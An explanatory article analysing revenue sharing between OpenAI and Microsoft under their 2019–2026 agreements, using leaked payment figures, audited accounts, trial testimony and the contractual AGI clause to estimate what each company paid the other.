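# Revenue sharing between OpenAI and Microsoft under their April 2026 agreement

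## How money moves between OpenAI and Microsoft

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement so that Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's technology. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue as before, but only through 2030 and up to a fixed total.

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published these terms on 27 April without giving the percentage or the total. Press reports put them at 20% and $38 billion. These payments are easy to confuse with other money that passes between the two companies, because Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest owners, its main supplier of computing and a seller of its models.

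### The companies and the $13 billion

OpenAI develops AI models. It sells subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and charges developers to build its models into their own software. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, saying it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, which can earn profits for shareholders while pursuing a stated public purpose. Its shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange, but *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported in December that it plans to list in 2027.

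Microsoft sells software such as Windows and Office and runs Azure, a cloud business that rents out computing in its data centres. OpenAI rents computing from Azure to train and run its models. Microsoft also sells those models to developers through Azure and to office workers as part of Copilot, its AI assistant.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced at the same time that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for commercialising its technology. Bass (2019) pointed out in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* that this gave Microsoft a prominent cloud customer. Some of the money Microsoft invested was therefore likely to come back as payments for Azure.

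In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It invested in OpenAI again in 2021, putting in $2 billion (Quartz, 2026), and made its largest investment in January 2023. Microsoft (2023) described that investment only as "multibillion", but Bass (2023) put it at $10 billion. Together with Microsoft's first investment, these come to $13 billion. The total is a commitment, of which Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026, though news accounts often treat it all as already spent.

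Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified about the companies' dealings in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Nadella described the earliest dealings as a loss leader, in which Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted services and hoped for a marketing benefit. Microsoft's three later investments each combined money with terms about technology. OpenAI got cash, custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing, while Microsoft got a licence, know-how and several ways of earning its money back.

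Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. An email of his from April 2022, which Musk's lawyer put in evidence, gives some idea why. As GeekWire reported, Nadella was preparing the $10 billion investment and wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had relied on Microsoft for the operating system of its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate that market.)

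### Four financial links

On an earnings call two days after the April 2026 amendment, an analyst asked Microsoft's executives what the amendment had changed. Nadella named the licence, OpenAI's role as a large customer, and Microsoft's equity, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, added the revenue share (Microsoft, 2026). Each of these four links between the companies has its own payer and condition for payment.

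Microsoft invested money in OpenAI in return for an equity stake, which is part ownership of the company. It gets cash back from the stake only if it sells shares or OpenAI distributes money to its shareholders, and the amount depends on what OpenAI turns out to be worth. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, and by June 2026 it had fallen to about 25%. The percentage can fall even if Microsoft sells nothing, because new investors receive new shares.

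OpenAI pays Microsoft for Azure computing, as any cloud customer does. The bill depends on how much computing OpenAI uses or has contracted to buy. These are by far the largest sums in the relationship. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders at the end of 2025. That is about $281 billion, to be spent over several years. Azure is no longer OpenAI's only cloud, as OpenAI also has deals with Amazon and Google.

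Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products in its own business through 2032. Since April 2026 the licence has been non-exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to others. Nadella called it "royalty free" on the earnings call, meaning that Microsoft owes OpenAI nothing for each use or sale. Hood linked this to the end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. That seems right, because until April Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by selling OpenAI's technology, which is roughly what a royalty is. "Royalty free" leaves out the cost of getting the licence, given how much access to the technology mattered to Microsoft when it invested in OpenAI.

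Until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft each paid the other a share of revenue. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions, according to a CNBC report that SiliconANGLE (2026) cited. Microsoft reportedly paid OpenAI about 20% of its own sales that used OpenAI's technology. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's payments were to continue until a panel of experts verified that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had described AGI in 2019 as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. The 2030 end date replaced that condition.

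### What a revenue share takes from $100 of sales

A revenue share is a payment set as a percentage of a company's sales, owed whether or not the company makes a profit. If OpenAI sells $100 of ChatGPT subscriptions, it owes Microsoft $20, whether salaries, research and computing cost OpenAI $70 or $130.

Like the company with $130 of costs, OpenAI loses money. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) listed ongoing losses among its problems in June, along with the agreement that gives Microsoft a fifth of its revenue. On these made-up numbers, OpenAI would lose $30 before paying Microsoft and $50 afterwards. It has to find the cash for the payment elsewhere, for example from its investors.

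Other ways of paying a backer would work quite differently. The table compares them for an imaginary company. Only the 20% rate comes from the reports about OpenAI. "Costs" means all costs before the payment to the backer.

| What the company owes | Sales $100, costs $130 | Sales $100, costs $70 | Sales $50, costs $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share of 20% | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| Profit share of 20% | $0 | $6 | $0 |
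| Dividend | Nothing unless directors declare one | Nothing unless directors declare one | Nothing unless directors declare one |
| Loan instalment of $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 |

A profit share is a percentage of what remains after costs, so a company that spends more than it earns owes nothing. A fast-growing company may choose to spend everything it takes in for years, and a backer with a 20% profit share would receive nothing during that time. A 20% revenue share pays the backer from the first sale. Revenue is also harder to dispute than profit, which depends on how the company accounts for its costs.

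Microsoft receives the revenue share under a contract, and would still be entitled to it if it sold all its OpenAI shares, unless the contract provides otherwise. Microsoft would also receive part of any dividend from OpenAI, because it owns shares. The directors decide whether to pay a dividend, and shareholders receive it in proportion to the shares they hold.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft shrink when its sales shrink, and they don't pay off a balance. A borrower, by contrast, owes fixed loan instalments even if sales collapse, and stops owing them once it has repaid the principal with interest. Microsoft's $13 billion bought it an ownership interest, and OpenAI is not repaying that money in instalments. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that OpenAI had no debt.

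Even with a cap, the revenue share differs from a loan, because the cap is only the most that the payments can add up to. On the published terms, if OpenAI's sales through 2030 are too low for its payments to reach the cap, OpenAI does not owe the difference.

Under the old arrangement, when Microsoft sold $100 of access to OpenAI's models through Azure, it owed OpenAI about $20. Microsoft now keeps the whole $100 and still pays for the data centres that run the models out of that.

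### Azure bills and the old limits on profit

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue and also pays for the Azure computing it uses. Suppose OpenAI sells $100 of ChatGPT subscriptions and spends $50 on Azure computing to serve those customers. Microsoft receives $70, made up of $20 in revenue share and $50 for Azure. Much less of the $50 is profit, because Microsoft has to build data centres and buy electricity to provide the computing. Only the $20 counts towards the cap on revenue share payments. If OpenAI moved the computing to another company's cloud, Microsoft would lose the $50 but still be entitled to the $20.

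Headline figures often combine revenue share with OpenAI's payments for Azure computing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. If all of this were revenue share at 20%, OpenAI would have sold $50 billion of products in three months, an implausibly large amount equal to more than half of Microsoft's own sales. Most of the $10 billion must therefore be something else, probably payments for Azure computing.

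The word "cap" can also cause confusion because OpenAI used it long before 2026. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it described the new entity as a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. This multiple never applied to Microsoft, which was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI negotiated a limit with each investor and expected later limits to be lower.

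The limit on Microsoft's return became public at the Musk trial. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times the money. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that the target would rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it, enough to double it in just under four years. Other investors had targets too, and an expert witness for Musk said OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to satisfy all of them. The nonprofit's residual share would have been only what was left after that. Nadella replied in court that the return could just as well have been zero.

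These limits applied to the return an investor could earn on its investment in OpenAI. The 2026 cap applies to what OpenAI pays Microsoft out of its sales, which it owes even in a year of heavy losses. Any returns above the old limits would have gone to the nonprofit, whereas money that OpenAI saves by reaching the 2026 cap stays in the company and benefits all its shareholders.

Reporters covering the trial used "profit share" for both arrangements, which makes them harder to tell apart. When Piedmont Exedra listed Microsoft's sources of income as Azure payments, "a profit share" and a return on equity, "a profit share" almost certainly meant the revenue share. When Luciano-Adams wrote that the 2025 reorganisation replaced a profit-sharing agreement with equity, the agreement in question was the old investment terms. In that reorganisation, in October 2025, the companies kept OpenAI's payments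 out of revenue but removed the limit on Microsoft's investment return. Six months later, they agreed to cap the revenue share.

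## What each company paid the other up to 2025

Until April 2026, OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue from ChatGPT and its API, the interface that developers use. Microsoft paid OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models to businesses on Azure, and also shared revenue from its search engine, Bing.

These terms come from reporters, who mostly cited unnamed sources. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, attributed OpenAI's rate to an October 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site. For Microsoft's rate on Azure sales, he quoted The Verge, another news site, which had spoken to people familiar with the arrangement.

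The rate on Bing is less certain. Zitron wrote only that Microsoft appeared to share "some percentage" of Bing's revenue. TechCrunch put the share at roughly 20%, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. Neither account specifies whether the share applied to all of Bing's revenue or only the part that depended on OpenAI's models, and neither mentions Copilot among the products on which Microsoft owed a share.

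Neither company had confirmed a rate by the end of 2025, though OpenAI acknowledged in October that a revenue share agreement existed. Muppidi, Holmes and colleagues reported in *OpenAI Plans to Slash Revenue Share to Microsoft After Restructuring* that OpenAI had been planning to lower the percentage it paid.

Suppose a business wanted $100 worth of access to an OpenAI model in 2025. If it bought from OpenAI, OpenAI paid Microsoft $20 and covered the computing from the remaining $80. If it bought on Azure, Microsoft paid OpenAI $20, kept $80, and ran the model in its own data centres at its own expense. OpenAI therefore made more from the direct sale only if the computing cost it less than $60.

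The Information reported in 2026 that businesses bought more access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI than from Microsoft during the three years when Microsoft was the only cloud provider selling them. In 2025, OpenAI sold nearly $2 billion directly to businesses and Microsoft sold $1.5 billion through Azure, according to the summary in *Microsoft's OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years* (Nayar, 2026). At 20% each, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft about $400 million on these sales and Microsoft would have owed OpenAI $300 million, so the two payments would nearly have cancelled out. OpenAI paid far more than it received because it also owed Microsoft 20% of its ChatGPT revenue.

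### The payments in the leaked documents

In November 2025 Zitron published quarterly figures, from documents he had seen, for the revenue share and for OpenAI's spending on Azure for inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests). He discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, and both companies declined to comment to the newspaper. The table gives both sums in millions of dollars. The last column divides the revenue share by 20% to show what OpenAI's revenue would have been if the payment were exactly a fifth of it.

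| Calendar quarter | Revenue share to Microsoft | Inference on Azure | Implied OpenAI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 77.3 | 547 | 387 |
| April–June 2024 | 109.5 | 748 | 548 |
| July–September 2024 | 139.2 | 1,005 | 696 |
| October–December 2024 | 167.8 | 1,467 | 839 |
| **All of 2024** | **493.8** | **3,767** | **2,469** |
| January–March 2025 | 206.4 | 2,075 | 1,032 |
| April–June 2025 | 248.3 | 2,947 | 1,242 |
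| July–September 2025 | 411.1 | 3,648 | 2,056 |
| **First nine months of 2025** | **865.9** | **8,670** | **4,329** |

The revenue share for the first half of 2025 comes to $454.7 million. Zitron later added that the figures follow accrual accounting, in which a company records an amount in the period when it earns or owes it. A late payment would therefore not move an amount into the next quarter's figures.

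In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly eight times as much on Azure inference as it paid Microsoft in revenue share. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent ten times as much. GeekWire reported that Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified in the Musk trial that the company's direct revenue from the partnership was about $9.5 billion through March 2025. If that total includes revenue-share payments, those made from January 2024 through March 2025 account for only about $700 million of it.

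The payment grew by 20% to 42% a quarter until mid-2025, then by 66% in one quarter. Zitron gave no reason for the jump. ChatGPT may have sold much better that summer. Another possible explanation depends on exactly what the documents measured.

### Why the payments look too small

If OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue without deductions, the payments imply that its 2024 revenue was $2.469 billion, about two-thirds of the $3.7 billion that news organisations had reported. For the first half of 2025, they imply revenue of $2.27 billion, just over half of the roughly $4.3 billion that The Information had reported.

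Monthly revenue figures that Zitron collected from press reports are also higher than the payments imply. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's revenue reached $300 million in August 2024, but the payments for that quarter imply an average of $232 million a month. In June 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that annual recurring revenue had reached $10 billion, or about $833 million a month, but the payments for that quarter imply $414 million a month.

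Zitron could not reconcile the numbers and suspected that OpenAI was calculating "annualized" revenue in a flattering way. A company can multiply sales from its best 30 days by twelve, which could produce a figure higher than its actual sales for the year. This doesn't explain the $4.3 billion, which was a six-month total that The Information took from OpenAI's financial disclosures to shareholders.

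TechCrunch's source said the leaked sums were net, meaning Microsoft had already subtracted what it owed OpenAI. Zitron had noted that his figures might not include payments from Microsoft to OpenAI. If the sums are net, dividing them by 20% understates OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI's gross payment to Microsoft is 20% of its reported revenue, so subtracting the leaked net payment from that amount should give an estimate of what Microsoft paid OpenAI.

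| | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported revenue | $3.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Gross share at 20% | $740 million | $860 million |
| Leaked payment, taken as net | $494 million | $455 million |
| Difference, assumed to be Microsoft's payments | $246 million | $405 million |
| Microsoft sales needed to produce it at 20% | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

The last row matches the revenue that seemed to be missing, but this isn't evidence that the estimate is right, because a gap of any size would have produced a match. If both companies paid the same rate, Microsoft's payment on every $100 of its sales would cancel OpenAI's payment on $100 of its own. Dividing the net payment by 20% would then understate OpenAI's revenue by exactly the amount of Microsoft's sales.

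On this reading, the net payment could also rise sharply even if OpenAI's sales did not. If the revenue share Microsoft owed OpenAI had fallen between the second and third quarters of 2025, a smaller amount would have been deducted from what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

The estimate assumes that both rates were exactly 20%, and it is quite sensitive to OpenAI's rate. If OpenAI had paid 18% on average in 2024, its gross share would have been $666 million, and the estimate of what Microsoft paid would fall from $246 million to $172 million. An error in Microsoft's rate would affect the estimate of its sales but not of what it paid.

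It also assumes that OpenAI owed the share on all of its reported revenue. The Verge's sources described a share of ChatGPT and API revenue, which may not cover everything. It probably excludes Microsoft's own payments to OpenAI, since it would be odd for OpenAI to owe Microsoft a fifth of that money. According to Zitron, the $10 billion figure from OpenAI's spokesperson excluded licensing revenue from the revenue share, which suggests that OpenAI normally counts those payments as revenue.

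Correcting for this is straightforward. Let R be OpenAI's total revenue, M the part that came from Microsoft, and N the net payment. OpenAI then owes 20% of R − M and receives M, so:

N = 0.2 × (R − M) − M, and therefore M = (0.2 × R − N) ÷ 1.2

Microsoft's payments come out one-sixth lower, at about $205 million for 2024 and $338 million for the first half of 2025.

Finally, the revenue and the payments have to cover the same period. Accrual accounting mostly ensures that they do, but later corrections could still move money between quarters. Rounding matters much less. If OpenAI's 2024 revenue was between $3.65 billion and $3.75 billion, the gross share changes by at most $10 million either way.

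### The audited accounts

In June 2026, Zitron (2026) published leaked figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified them independently, as Tolomia (2026) noted in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. In *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) still found it "hard to know what to think" of the figures. But they are considerably stronger evidence than the payment documents from November 2025, because an auditor had examined the accounts and a second newsroom had checked the figures.

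OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Its 2025 costs were $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The net loss was larger, at $38.5 billion, mostly for accounting reasons. Before the reorganisation of October 2025, investors held rights that could convert into equity, and OpenAI had to record a loss whenever those rights became more valuable. According to *OpenAI's revenue isn't keeping up with its expenses*, Osipov's summary of the Financial Times story, one of the newspaper's sources put the 2025 loss at $8 billion without this and other non-cash items.

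Whatever the loss, a full 20% share of $13.07 billion in revenue is $2.61 billion.

The accounts also rule out Zitron's suspicion that press reports had inflated OpenAI's revenue. The audited figure for 2024 is $3.7 billion, as reporters had said. In November 2025 he wrote that he could not see how OpenAI would reach the $13 billion projected for that year, but seven months later his own documents confirmed that it had. The payments he had published were therefore much less than a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

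Microsoft's share is a less certain explanation for the difference. According to the accounts, Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in all of 2025. The estimate above gives $405 million for the first six months alone, or $338 million after correcting for double counting. Both estimates exceed the payment for the full year.

The $303 million is very close to 20% of the $1.5 billion in Azure sales that Nayar reported, which is $300 million. The two figures may not be independent, though. The Information drew on OpenAI's private financial documents, as well as company filings and people familiar with the business, so it may have used the same accounts or even calculated the sales from the payment. If the figures are independent, they are good evidence for the 20% rate on Azure, and they leave almost nothing for Bing. Perhaps the Bing share was tiny, or OpenAI recorded it somewhere else.

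The full-year figures have the same problem as those for the first half. OpenAI's gross share of $2.61 billion, minus Microsoft's $303 million, should have left a net payment of about $2.31 billion. The November documents account for $866 million of that by the end of September. OpenAI would have had to pay the other $1.44 billion in the last quarter, three and a half times as much as in the quarter before. According to Osipov, OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month by the end of the year, so its revenue for the quarter can hardly have exceeded $6 billion, and a fifth of that is $1.2 billion. This leaves at least $245 million unexplained, and probably a good deal more, since revenue was still climbing in October and Microsoft would have had its own share to subtract.

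Netting therefore explains part of the shortfall. If Microsoft's $303 million was spread evenly over the year, about $150 million of it fell in the first half. The shortfall in that half was $405 million, so about $250 million remains unexplained.

Some of OpenAI's revenue was probably exempt from the share. For the first half of 2025, OpenAI's net payment of $455 million plus $150 million from Microsoft makes a gross share of about $605 million. That is 20% of $3 billion, which was 70% of OpenAI's revenue. The exempt proportion can't have been as large in 2024. If OpenAI had owed 20% of 70% of that year's revenue, its gross share would have been $518 million. That would leave only $24 million for Microsoft's payments, implying that Microsoft sold $120 million of OpenAI's models. Those sales would then have had to grow more than twelvefold in a year to reach $1.5 billion.

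Something new in 2025, such as a large one-off deal, therefore seems to have brought in revenue without adding to the share. One candidate in the accounts is the $867 million that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, paid OpenAI that year. Zitron did not report what the money was for or when it arrived. If it was revenue, came in the first half of the year and fell outside the share, the estimate of Microsoft's payments for those six months drops from $405 million to $232 million, or to $193 million with the correction for double counting. Both figures are much closer to the $150 million inferred from the accounts. This explanation is speculative, and a lower rate on some products could produce the same result.

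The $303 million may also be incomplete. Microsoft might have credited part of what it owed against OpenAI's Azure bills, and OpenAI might have recorded that credit as a lower cost instead of income. The $303 million is consistent with the reported Azure sales, which makes this less likely, but only to the extent that the two figures are independent.

### Where the revenue share sits in the accounts

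A line in the accounts for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would settle most of this. Neither Zitron's report nor Osipov's summary of the Financial Times story contains one. Zitron did list OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025 by category:

| Category | Expenses to Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $527 million |
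| General and administrative | $42 million |
| **Total** | **$17.2 billion** |

The revenue share is most likely part of cost of revenue, which covers the direct costs of serving customers. The sales and marketing charge is too small to include it, because Microsoft had already received $866 million by September. It would be odd to record a payment that depends on sales under research and development, which Zitron thinks mostly covers the cost of training models. OpenAI could also have subtracted the share before stating its revenue, in which case its customers paid more than $13.07 billion and the unexplained gap is larger.

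Subtracting the inference bill from cost of revenue does not give the revenue share, because the categories don't match. According to the November documents, OpenAI had spent $8.67 billion on Azure inference by September 2025, more than the $6.05 billion charge for the full year. In 2024, its inference bill of $3.77 billion exceeded its entire cost of revenue from all suppliers, $2.65 billion. If both sets of documents are accurate, OpenAI must book a large part of its inference spending under other headings, probably research and development.

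OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, plus $21 million and $58 million under other liabilities. Zitron did not say how much of this was revenue share and how much was unpaid Azure bills.

OpenAI's gross payment in 2025 isn't reported on a separate line, so the best available estimate is a range. The upper end is $2.61 billion, a full 20% of OpenAI's revenue. The lower end assumes that the net payment in the last quarter equalled the $411 million of the quarter before, which makes the net total for the year about $1.28 billion. Adding back the $303 million that Microsoft paid OpenAI gives $1.58 billion. Microsoft was thus returning between 12% and 19% of what OpenAI owed it in 2025, the last full year before Microsoft's own payments ended.

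## Renegotiation from 2025 to early 2026

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft grew with its sales, from about $740 million in 2024 to as much as $2.6 billion in 2025, before subtracting what Microsoft owed in return. OpenAI projected more than $13 billion in revenue share payments for 2026 and 2027 combined, mostly to Microsoft, according to *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*, a note by the research firm Sacra. Because OpenAI was losing money, part of the money it raised from new investors would in effect go to Microsoft, an existing investor.

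The contract also made Microsoft the only cloud provider that could offer OpenAI's models, so businesses on Amazon's cloud couldn't buy them there. OpenAI wanted Microsoft to support its reorganisation into a more conventional for-profit company, which would make it easier to raise capital and list its shares. The talks took nearly a year. *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* (Ford and Ghaffary, 2025) described Microsoft as the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors. OpenAI later named its reliance on Microsoft as a business risk in a document resembling a share prospectus, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

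Microsoft was mainly worried that its rights under the partnership could change or end once OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely because of one impressive model. Shareholders disliked the uncertainty too, and Microsoft's shares rose by as much as 4.2% on the day the companies announced new terms.

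### The plan to cut OpenAI's payments

Months before it had a deal, OpenAI told investors that it expected to share a smaller percentage of its revenue. In May 2025, The Information reported on financial documents in which OpenAI expected the share going to partners, including Microsoft, to fall from 20% to 10% by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Reduce Revenue Sharing With Microsoft*. By September, The Information reported that OpenAI expected the share to fall from just under 20% in 2025 to roughly 8% by the end of the decade. OpenAI would keep more than $50 billion as a result, which it needed for computing.

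The "just under 20%" figure suggests OpenAI's 2025 payments were near the top of the $1.58 billion to $2.61 billion range estimated above, but it was a projection made before the year ended.

Reuters' *OpenAI to share 8% of its revenue with Microsoft, partners* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the $50 billion in savings was a yearly or a cumulative figure. The Information's phrase "through 2030" suggests it was cumulative, and so does the size of OpenAI's revenue. Cutting the rate from 20% to 8% would save OpenAI $12 on every $100 of revenue, so saving $50 billion in a single year would require $417 billion in revenue that year, about 32 times its 2025 revenue.

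Even the cumulative figure depends on very large growth in sales. The rate was to fall over several years, so OpenAI would have saved the full $12 per $100 of sales only at the end of that period. Its projected sales through 2030 must therefore have totaled more than $417 billion. At an unchanged 20% rate, it would owe Microsoft more than $83 billion on those sales.

Microsoft was to get about a third of the reorganised OpenAI in return for accepting a lower revenue-share rate, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*. The companies had signed a non-binding agreement that month, but it was unclear whether the agreement included the lower rate.

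OpenAI hoped to negotiate Microsoft's share of its revenue down to 8%, but Microsoft does not appear to have ever agreed to the cut. In October 2025, people familiar with the matter told Ford and Ghaffary that Microsoft was still entitled to 20%, and in April 2026 Microsoft announced that the payments would continue "at the same percentage".

Microsoft got roughly the stake that The Information's sources had described. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%, close to a third. If the sources meant the stake before those rounds, Microsoft received the stake it was supposed to get for accepting a lower rate, but also kept the old rate. It did concede on timing by letting OpenAI pay later.

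### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft backed OpenAI's reorganisation and received about 27% of the company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26%.

OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times its 2025 revenue. For Microsoft to receive as much through a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would have to sell $1.25 trillion of products. But a much smaller portion of the Azure money will be profit than of the revenue-share money. The companies did not announce how many years the purchases would cover.

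In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, in effect exchanging it for one very large order from OpenAI. Since Azure stopped being its exclusive provider, OpenAI had been allowed to use other suppliers, such as Oracle, only if it offered Microsoft the business first. It could now go straight to a competitor.

The agreement partly loosened the restrictions on selling. OpenAI could now offer non-API products on any cloud, but API products stayed exclusive to Azure, even if OpenAI developed them with another company. The only exception was for US national security customers, who could get API access on any cloud.

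Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models below a limit on computing power, which the companies set well above the size of the largest systems then in training.

OpenAI's revenue share would continue until a panel of experts verified AGI, but with payments spread "over a longer period of time". For example, if OpenAI owed Microsoft $20 on $100 of subscriptions, it might pay $12 soon and $8 a few years later. OpenAI could use the $8 in the meantime, so the delay would work like a loan from Microsoft, interest-free unless the contract says otherwise. The companies published neither a payment schedule nor an interest rate.

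The delay makes later figures harder to interpret, because what OpenAI owes for a year's sales can now differ from what it pays that year. Sacra wrote that the new terms moved part of the burden into later years, but did not say whether its figure of $13 billion for 2026 and 2027 was the amount owed or the amount paid. If it was the amount owed, the 20% rate implies that OpenAI expected about $65 billion of sales over the two years. Some of the $3.64 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft at the end of 2025 may have been deferred revenue share.

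### Whether the payments had an end date

Secondary sources disagree about how long OpenAI's payments were to last under the October agreement. Sacra said they would end in 2032, while Ford and Ghaffary gave no year and said they would end when AGI was verified. The Information had reported in September that Microsoft was entitled to its 20% through 2030 under the original agreement.

The companies' announcement contains both years, but neither applies to the revenue share:

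| Term of the October 2025 agreement | When it would end |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share | When the panel verified AGI |
| Azure's exclusive right to OpenAI's API | At AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI earlier |

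The published terms set no fixed end date for the revenue share. Sacra probably took its 2032 date from the terms covering rights to models and products. The contract is not public, and it could contain an end date that the companies left out of their summary. It seems unlikely that the contract kept the original agreement's 2030 date for the revenue share, since the companies mentioned 2030 as the latest end date for the research rights and would have had good reason to do the same for the revenue share.

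It is also unclear how verification would have affected payments that OpenAI had already deferred. Ford and Ghaffary wrote that Microsoft would no longer get a cut of OpenAI's revenue after that point. This most naturally means that OpenAI would have owed nothing on later sales but would still have had to pay what it owed on earlier ones. Microsoft could then have kept receiving payments for years after AGI was verified.

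### The AGI condition

OpenAI had to keep sharing its revenue until it declared that it had reached AGI and the panel agreed. Reaching a sales target or a total amount paid would not have ended the arrangement.

AGI had been part of the partnership from its start in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is reasonable for a goal but hard to apply in a contract. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asked how anyone could measure AGI without first putting the systems to work, and noted that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

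In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quoted, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder instead described the report as saying that the $100 billion requirement was added to the test of outperforming humans.

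When the condition could be met depended largely on whether OpenAI had to earn the money or only have systems capable of earning it. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test based on actual profits would probably not have been met before the 2030s. A test based on capability could have been met much sooner, with a persuasive enough forecast.

The 2023 test also depended on the old limits on investors' profits. The companies abolished those limits in October 2025, which left no maximum profit for OpenAI's systems to reach. They may have kept $100 billion as a fixed number or written a new definition, but they published neither. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said only that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026).

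Fortune called the panel a win for Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone. OpenAI still had to make the declaration, but this was little disadvantage to Microsoft, which had no reason to want one. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, what evidence they would consider or whether either side could challenge the result.

OpenAI had reason to want a verified declaration of AGI, which would have ended its obligation to share a fifth of its revenue with Microsoft, Azure's exclusive right to its API and Microsoft's access to its research methods. If the whole revenue-sharing arrangement ended, OpenAI would presumably also have lost Microsoft's payments to it, but those were much smaller than its payments to Microsoft.

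The two chief executives also disagreed about what AGI was. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Nadella had dismissed the idea earlier that year as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10%. If AGI were judged by Nadella's standard, the payments might have continued indefinitely.

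This left OpenAI unable to tell future shareholders whether it would pay Microsoft a fifth of its revenue for two more years or for twenty. Microsoft had a growing income that a panel of outside experts could end. Lenders and investors can value a payment that stops in 2030 much more easily than one that stops when experts agree about a disputed concept.

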